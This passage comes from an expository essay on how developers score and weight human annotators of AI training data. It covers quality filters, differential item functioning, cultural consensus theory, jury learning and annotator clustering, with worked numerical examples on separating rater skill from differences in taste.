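A group can also lose influence through tests and entry requirements unrelated to its taste. A rater who learned English as a second language may miss sarcasm in a seed question. It is then fair to give that rater less weight when judging sarcasm, but the lower weight also reduces their influence on judgments about whether advice about ageing parents would seem insulting in their own country. Munir and colleagues report that people in a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may call the same depictions representative.

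Recruitment rules and equipment limit who can take part before any test is given. For their image study, Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people in the United States or Britain who spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had an approval rate of 95 or above on the recruitment site. If more educated people see slightly less harm, as in PluriHarms, the education requirement alone would make the pool slightly more lenient. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only smartphones, which can't run most labelling tasks.

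Experience with the format matters too. In *Online panels in social science research*, 94.1% of people on Mechanical Turk passed a four-question screening test, compared with 68.3% on another service, Prime Panels. If a pool were recruited equally from both, 58% of those who passed the test would be Mechanical Turk workers. Regular workers on such sites may simply have more practice at spotting trick questions.

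Raters can also change their answers to suit the test. Munir and colleagues describe workers who try to guess what the client wants because they fear losing pay. If half of B's raters learned to answer as A would, the sympathetic reply's share on divided comparisons would fall from 58% to 34%, even with equal weights. Those raters' seed scores would rise to 90%, and the developer might mistake this for better judgment.

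### What quality filters remove

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters based on raters' answers remove careless people or people with unusual opinions. They used two datasets that still contained answers from raters the organisers had classed as spammers. In one, 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 of them were classed as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 classed as spammers.

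On the safety data, two of the filters, MACE and a simple measure of agreement with other raters, identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. On the survey data, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone did. When the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average answers moved further from those of the genuine raters, and the filters often removed people for disagreeing.

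The filters performed poorly because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who always chose the most common answer, the agreement filter rarely caught them. The researchers showed that filtering can narrow the range of opinions, but they didn't measure whether it removed more people from some demographic groups than others.

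A few surveys provide evidence on that question, though they used attention checks rather than tests of judgment. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, Mede, Cologna and colleagues (2025) used two checks, which 4% and 24% of people failed. Failures were especially common in Brazil, India and Türkiye. Mede and colleagues add that younger, male and less educated people typically fail such checks more often. Removing everyone who fails would therefore make an international pool older, better educated and less representative of some countries.

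*Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* (Braitman, Strowger and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of American students in which failing a check was unrelated to most personal characteristics, and it suggests that filtering may not limit diversity. But Black participants failed more often. Recruitment may explain part of this difference, because students who took part for course credit failed more checks than other students, and in one of the studies 39% of them were Black, compared with 21% of the others.

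Filters can also disadvantage raters who see little harm. Rastogi and colleagues used five plainly harmless images as attention checks, so anyone who always answered "not harmful" would pass. To catch such people, they manually reviewed raters who gave that answer for more than 35 of about 55 images. Men and White raters gave lower harm scores on average, so they were probably more likely to face a review. The reviewers looked at comments and timing before discarding anyone's work, which gave careful but lenient raters a chance to stay.

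### Plural voting and the demographic objection

John Stuart Mill supported giving some people extra votes, but he also saw a need to limit unequal influence. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed using occupation as rough evidence of ability, so a foreman might have more votes than a labourer. He would have preferred to test education directly, but no trustworthy national examination existed. He wanted poor people to be able to earn extra votes by passing such an examination. Seed questions try to test raters directly in a similar way.

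Mill also insisted that the people with extra votes, or the class most of them belonged to, must never be able to outvote everyone else. The weights in the two-group example break this rule, because A's 40 raters hold 58% of the total weight. Capping A's total at B's would leave the groups tied on comparisons where they disagree. But a developer could set this cap only if it knew which raters belonged to which group.

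David Estlund's demographic objection is that the better-educated may share a bias that cancels the benefit of their education. This objection applies even when the answer key is correct. Suppose group A's raters are right 95% of the time on ordinary questions and group B's are right 80% of the time. But A's raters all trained in the same profession and trust replies written in its style, so when such a reply is wrong, only 10% of them notice. B's raters are still right 80% of the time on those questions. Nobody knows about the bias, so the seed test has no questions that would reveal it.

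The test correctly identifies A's raters as better on ordinary questions and gives them weights of 2.94, compared with 1.39 for B's. On the questions affected by the bias, the right answer would get 52% of the vote if all raters counted equally, but only 39% with these weights. A developer could correct for biases linked to gender, schooling or country, but not for one that nobody has identified. This is more of a concern because Maurer and colleagues' findings suggest that standard demographic categories are a poor guide to where people's judgments differ.

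Defenders of rule by the competent have several answers, one of which comes from Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Caplan compared economists' opinions with those of the American public and found that most of the gap remained after he adjusted for differences such as income, job security and ideology. He concluded that economists' training explained much of it. This is a good reply to someone who blames a particular bias, but no adjustment can rule out biases that nobody has measured.

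Jason Brennan argues that most people vote for what they believe is good for the country rather than for themselves, so well-informed voters needn't neglect groups they don't belong to. The image study provides some indirect support. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find an image, the figure for Black and White raters fell from 57% to 53% and the figure for women and men from 55% to 52%, so thinking about other people narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

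A defender of weighting can also point out that anyone could suspect a hidden bias in any selected group, including surgeons who have passed their exams. If suspicion alone were enough to reject a selection, nobody could ever choose people for their skill. This reply works well for factual questions, where a better record is strong evidence of better answers. It is weaker for comparisons on which raters disagree, because a high score there may show only that a rater shares the taste of whoever wrote the answer key.

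### Whom equal weights favour

Equal weights favour whichever group is largest in the pool. In the two-group example, B wins every comparison on which the groups disagree, just as A wins almost every one when A's key is used. If B is larger only because the developer recruited on a site that B's members use more, its majority is weak evidence of what users want.

Careless raters benefit too. Suppose 85 careful raters judge whether a reply is harmful and 55% of them say it is. If another 15 raters click "safe" every time, only 47% of the whole pool calls the reply harmful, so the careless raters reverse the careful majority's decision. The safety data that Fleisig and colleagues used had about the same share of spammers.

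A developer who keeps equal weights therefore still has to justify the choice of raters. In the two-group example, the 58% vote for sympathy shows that most of the hired raters prefer it. Whether the vote also reflects what most users prefer depends on how the developer hired the raters.

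## Separating skill from taste in scores and weights

When one group's raters score lower than another's on seed questions, the developer needs to know whether the lower-scoring group has worse judgment or just different tastes. Statistical tests can help find the questions on which taste decides the score. Some methods of scoring and weighting raters also reduce the effect of taste, but someone still has to decide how much influence each group should have.

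### Differential item functioning

People who design exams face the same problem. A question shows differential item functioning if equally able people from different groups have different chances of getting it right. To test for this, an analyst takes people from each group who did equally well on the other questions and compares how often they got this one right.

Suppose 40 raters from group A and 60 from group B take a seed test, and members of group A wrote the answer key. In one question, one of the two replies contains a dead link. In another, one reply goes straight to advice and the other begins with sympathy, and the key marks the first as better. The table splits the raters by their scores on the other questions.

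| Score on the other questions | Group | Raters | Right on the dead link | Right on advice or sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | 30 | 27 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| High | B | 30 | 27 (90%) | 18 (60%) |
| Low | A | 10 | 5 (50%) | 6 (60%) |
| Low | B | 30 | 15 (50%) | 9 (30%) |

On the dead link question, 80% of A's raters are right, compared with 70% of B's. Raters with similar scores do equally well in both groups, so the gap comes from A's larger share of high scorers and reflects skill. On the advice question, B's raters do 30 points worse than A's raters with similar scores, so skill on the rest of the test can't explain that gap.

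The Mantel–Haenszel method summarises such a table in one number. In each score band, the analyst multiplies the number of A's raters who are right by the number of B's who are wrong, and divides by the size of the band. The analyst then does the same for A's wrong answers and B's right ones, adds up each set and takes the ratio:

(27 × 12 / 60 + 6 × 21 / 40) / (3 × 18 / 60 + 4 × 9 / 40) = 4.75

An A rater's odds of agreeing with the key are almost five times those of a B rater with a similar score. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. For the dead link, A and B raters with similar scores have equal odds of agreeing with the key.

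The method works only if most of the other questions are fair. If A's taste also shaped a fifth of them, B's scores would understate B's skill, and the analyst would match careful B raters with less careful A raters. To correct for this, analysts usually remove the flagged questions, match people again on the rest and repeat. This doesn't help if A's taste shaped every question equally, because none would be flagged.

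Someone has to read the flagged question, because taste may not be the reason for the flag. B's raters may have missed sarcasm in a second language, or A may include nurses who knew a medical fact. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this kind of test for criteria that people can interpret differently, such as "helpful". The developer should rewrite a question if raters disagree because they read it differently, but rewriting won't help if they disagree about values. *GRASP* (2023) describes a broader test of whether disagreement across a whole dataset is associated with traits such as gender or age more than chance would explain.

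### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists often interview people about plants, illnesses or customs without knowing the right answers or who knows them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge from how much people agree with each other. Like the Dawid–Skene model, the method assumes one answer key for everyone and independent errors. It also assumes all the questions are equally hard.

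A person's competence D is the probability of knowing an answer rather than guessing it. On a two-choice question, a guess is right half the time, so the person's accuracy is D + (1 − D)/2. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ agree with probability

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2.

The product of two raters' competences is therefore twice their agreement rate minus 1. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and raters 2 and 3 on 70%. The products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The square of rater 1's competence is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so rater 1's competence is 0.9. Raters 2 and 3 have competences of 0.8 and 0.5. The three raters' accuracies are therefore 95%, 90% and 75%. Romney and colleagues then combine the answers with Bayes' theorem, which for two choices gives the log-odds rule.

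They tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers. The method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It failed on a question about the star of *Spartacus*, because most students believed his surname was Burton. With only four students, it got 37 right.

These were questions of fact. Romney and colleagues warn that the questions must belong to a shared belief system, "not idiosyncratic preferences", and give a way to check this. The analyst makes a table of the corrected agreement between every pair of people and splits it into separate patterns. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. If everyone shares one answer key, one pattern should dominate. The students' eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The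 largest was about five times the next, and the other four were small and similar.

A ratio of 3 to 1 between the two largest eigenvalues, which researchers often accept as evidence of a single key, is too lenient a test for detecting differences in taste. In the earlier example of 40 raters in A and 60 in B, all equally careful, the groups favour different replies in 20% of comparisons. The two largest eigenvalues would be about 52 and 12, a ratio of 4.3, so the pool would pass the test despite having two keys. The method would estimate B's accuracy at 88% and A's at 83%, just because B is larger. Even with two groups of equal size, the ratio would fall to 3 only if they differed on a quarter of comparisons.

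*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the rule to 20 panels of four AI personas, one panel per country. Every panel passed, including one whose personas were split on a third of the scenarios. The rule can also be too strict. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), four of eight datasets had ratios between 2.6 and 2.8, yet a consensus model performed well on them.

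### When there are several keys

It is more informative to look for the point where the eigenvalues drop sharply. In the example, 52 and 12 would both stand well above the rest, which would reflect only chance. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, use the number of large eigenvalues as a first estimate of the number of keys. In their model, each person belongs to one group with its own key, and the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers:

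- the first person's correlation with their own group's key
- the second person's correlation with their own group's key
- the correlation between the two keys.

Each rater in groups A and B correlates at 0.8 with their own group's key, and the two keys correlate at 0.6. Two raters from the same group therefore correlate at 0.64, and two from different groups at 0.38.

The analyst fits the model with one key, then two, and so on. After each fit, the analyst simulates new answers from the model and checks whether their eigenvalues resemble those of the real answers. The analyst then uses the smallest number of keys that passes this check. On simulated data with three groups of 20 people answering 30 questions, the method put everyone in the right group. Anders and colleagues also recovered groups with as few as six members. But they note that the eigenvalues may not reveal a second group that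 is much smaller than the first or has a very similar key. Both are likely among raters, whose groups may differ on only 5% of comparisons.

These models treat every question separately, so they can't predict a group's answer to a new one. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) replaces each group's list of answers with a formula that predicts the group's answer from a neural network's numerical description of the item. Gürkan and Suchow tested this on judgments of risk, healthy food, leadership, faces and humour, and report that it generalised well to new items. Reward models need the same ability because users' prompts are nearly always new.

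The word "competence" is misleading when the questions concern values. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries and from ten language models. In some subjects, models scored higher on competence than the people whose culture the survey was measuring. Pothugunta and Lalor explain that a high score means the answers are close to the majority's pattern, not that the respondent has better cultural knowledge. A rater who copied a language model's answers might score well for the same reason.

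### Scoring raters only on shared questions

If a developer can tell which seed questions divide the groups, the simplest remedy is to leave those questions out of the score. In the example of groups A and B, a 100-question test would have 80 questions the groups agree on and 20 they disagree on.

| Questions marked | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Weight of each A rater | Weight of each B rater | Vote for sympathy on divided comparisons |
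|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, with A's key | 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 43% |
| The 80 shared questions | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 58% |

If raters are scored only on the shared questions, equally careful raters get the same accuracy and the same weight, whichever group wrote the key. Finding these questions doesn't require many people when raters pick their own group's favourite 90% of the time. If five raters from each group answer every candidate question, both majorities will match their groups' real preferences about 98% of the time.

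But the 58% vote for sympathy depends on B having 60 of the 100 raters. If the groups had equal influence, the vote would be tied, and if A had 60% of the influence, sympathy would get 42%. Seed scores can't show which of these results is right.

A developer could match each group's share to its share of users. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues for paying special attention to the people a statement targets. If a statement may demean a demographic group, its members are the most affected and probably know the most about the harm. This argument combines what Coyne calls authority and evidence, and supports using different shares for different questions. It gives little guidance on advice and sympathy, where neither group is a target.

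### Whether the item, the rater or the wording causes the disagreement

Sorting questions in advance works only if a question that divides people in the test also divides them in ordinary work. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how far disagreement depends on the way researchers ask. They divided 720 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data among 33 graduate students, with two students judging each comparison. The students rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better reply and said how much better it was.

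Overall agreement was similar in both formats, at 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Large disagreements, of three points or more, occurred in about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons, but mostly on different items. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. In only 60% of cases did individual students choose the reply they had rated higher or give a tie both times.

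Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. That may overstate the case. With only two raters per item, one person's slip can create a large disagreement, and slips would fall on different items each time even if some items were hard in both formats. An overlap of 0.25 is also higher than the roughly 0.1 to 0.15 that chance would produce.

The study provides less evidence about the choice of raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared people with language models, whose large disagreements overlapped with people's by less than 0.07. They didn't compare different groups of people, so we can't tell from the results how much disagreement comes from taste. The main lesson for a developer is to sort seed questions in the same format as the real work, with several raters from each group.

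### Weighting within groups

A developer can also fix each group's total influence and use scores only to divide it among the members:

rater's share = group's share × rater's weight / total weight of the group

Suppose group A has 40% of the influence. Ten of its 40 raters are right 95% of the time on shared questions and the other 30 are right 75% of the time, so their log-odds weights are 2.94 and 1.10. Each of the ten gets 1.9% of the total influence and each of the others gets 0.7%, but group A's total stays at 40%.

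If there are too few shared questions, the developer can score raters against their own group's answers, as Ivey and colleagues do with NUTMEG. Their model assumes that on each item, a rater either gives their group's answer or answers out of personal habit, regardless of the item. A rater's competence is the probability of doing the first. The model estimates these probabilities and each group's answers together.

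Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on the resulting labels and tested how well they predicted each group's spread of opinion. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted this better than those trained on majority votes or the original labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. They attribute this to opinions about offensiveness in that dataset not following the demographic groups they used.

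### Splitting facts from values

Another option is to split each judgment into a factual part and a part that depends on taste, and weight raters by skill only on the factual part. In the care-home example, seed scores would set raters' weights when they judge whether a reply contains a false statement, but every rater would count equally when they judge which reply gives better advice.

The developer still has to combine the two answers. If 58% of raters prefer the reply with the false claim when they ignore the error, the result depends on how serious the error is, which is partly a question of values. The developer can avoid setting a penalty for the error by telling raters about it before they choose. The raters would then decide for themselves whether the plan is still worth following, and their votes would count equally.

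Splitting the question takes two rounds of work, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest that people may answer a split question differently from a single one. A developer could reduce the work by using two rounds only when raters report a possible error. But some comparisons, such as whether a medical reply sounds too confident, can't be split cleanly.

### Capping the ratio of weights

A cap limits the ratio between any two raters' weights. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. With A's key, each A rater has 2.1 times the weight of each B rater, so sympathy loses. With a cap of 1.5, A's 40 raters count as much as B's 60 and the vote is tied. With a cap of 1.25, sympathy wins with 54%.

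The same cap also limits the benefit of real skill. In the earlier panel of one 90% rater and two 60% raters, the log-odds rule always follows the best rater. With a cap of 1.5, the two weaker raters can together outvote the best one, so the panel does no better than a simple majority vote. The best rater could outvote the other two only if the cap were above 2.

A strict cap therefore suits questions of taste best, and a loose one suits questions of fact. A developer who can't tell these apart has to risk either applying a strict cap to questions of fact or a loose one to questions of taste.

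### Juries and clusters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers directly control each group's share by setting the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system fills the seats with matching annotators from a labelled dataset and predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the typical verdict.

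Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for detecting toxic comments. Their juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset implicitly did, and changed 14% of decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every juror.

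The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. For groups A and B, moving 11 of 100 seats from B to A would make advice win, so a developer can see that the result depends heavily on the choice of shares. But jury learning doesn't measure skill, so a careless annotator can fill a seat as easily as a careful one. A developer could fix this by using scores on shared questions to choose jurors within each group.

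Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators by how they label, which requires no personal information about them. They measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labelled, then cluster those who agree most, usually into three groups. The majority decides the label within each cluster. A single model learns to predict each cluster's labels separately, and a vote combines the predictions.

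They tested the idea on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in many languages, mostly African ones. Fifteen of their 40 datasets had enough annotators for clustering. The table shows the average F1 score across those datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the model learns to predict | All 15 datasets | Without three doubtful baselines |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's label | 53 | 58 |
| Each annotator's labels | 57 | 61 |
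| Each cluster's labels | 64 | 64 |

In three datasets, the majority-label model scored almost exactly what it would have by giving every text the most common label, so it probably learned nothing. Excluding those datasets makes the comparison fairer, and clustering still gained about 6 points. Belay and colleagues explain that some annotators label too few items for a model to learn their individual habits, and clustering pools their labels with those of similar people.

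Belay and colleagues scored the predictions against the original majority labels, so the results don't show that minority views survive. The final vote also involves an implicit choice about how much weight each cluster gets. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, clusters of three, three and five people had one vote each, although one cluster had supplied only 1,266 labels and another 9,736. A cluster of careless people who all click the same answer would also get a full vote.

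### What these corrections cost

Small groups give noisy results. If three raters from a group judge an item and each gives the group's real answer 75% of the time, their majority will be wrong 16% of the time, and careful members who gave the right answer will lose marks. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreements were rare, so it could count careless errors as differences in taste.

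One remedy is to pull each rater's estimated score toward the average for their group. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that this improved the recovery of true labels in simulations. But it lowers the score of a careful person who belongs to a careless group. Pulling everyone toward the average of the whole pool avoids treating people differently because of their group, but ignores real differences between groups.

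Group labels are also crude. Two women of the same age may disagree with each other about sympathy and advice more than either disagrees with her brother. *Beyond Consensus* warns against assuming that a group's average view predicts what its members think. Clustering people by their answers avoids that assumption, but it requires more data, and a cluster may reflect shared errors instead of shared taste. Demographic labels also require the developer to collect and protect personal information.

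Most seriously, these corrections can hide a real difference in skill. Suppose most of group B believes that antibiotics cure colds. The groups would disagree on every question about this, and a developer who kept only the questions they agree on would remove the evidence of B's mistake. Fixing each group's share of the weight has a similar effect. If one A rater is right about medicine 95% of the time and two B raters are each right 70% of the time, a panel that follows the A rater is right 95% of the time, but a panel that fixes A's share at one third is right only 89% of the time. Developers can avoid this by keeping independently checked facts in the test even when the groups disagree about them, and by fixing group shares only for questions of taste.
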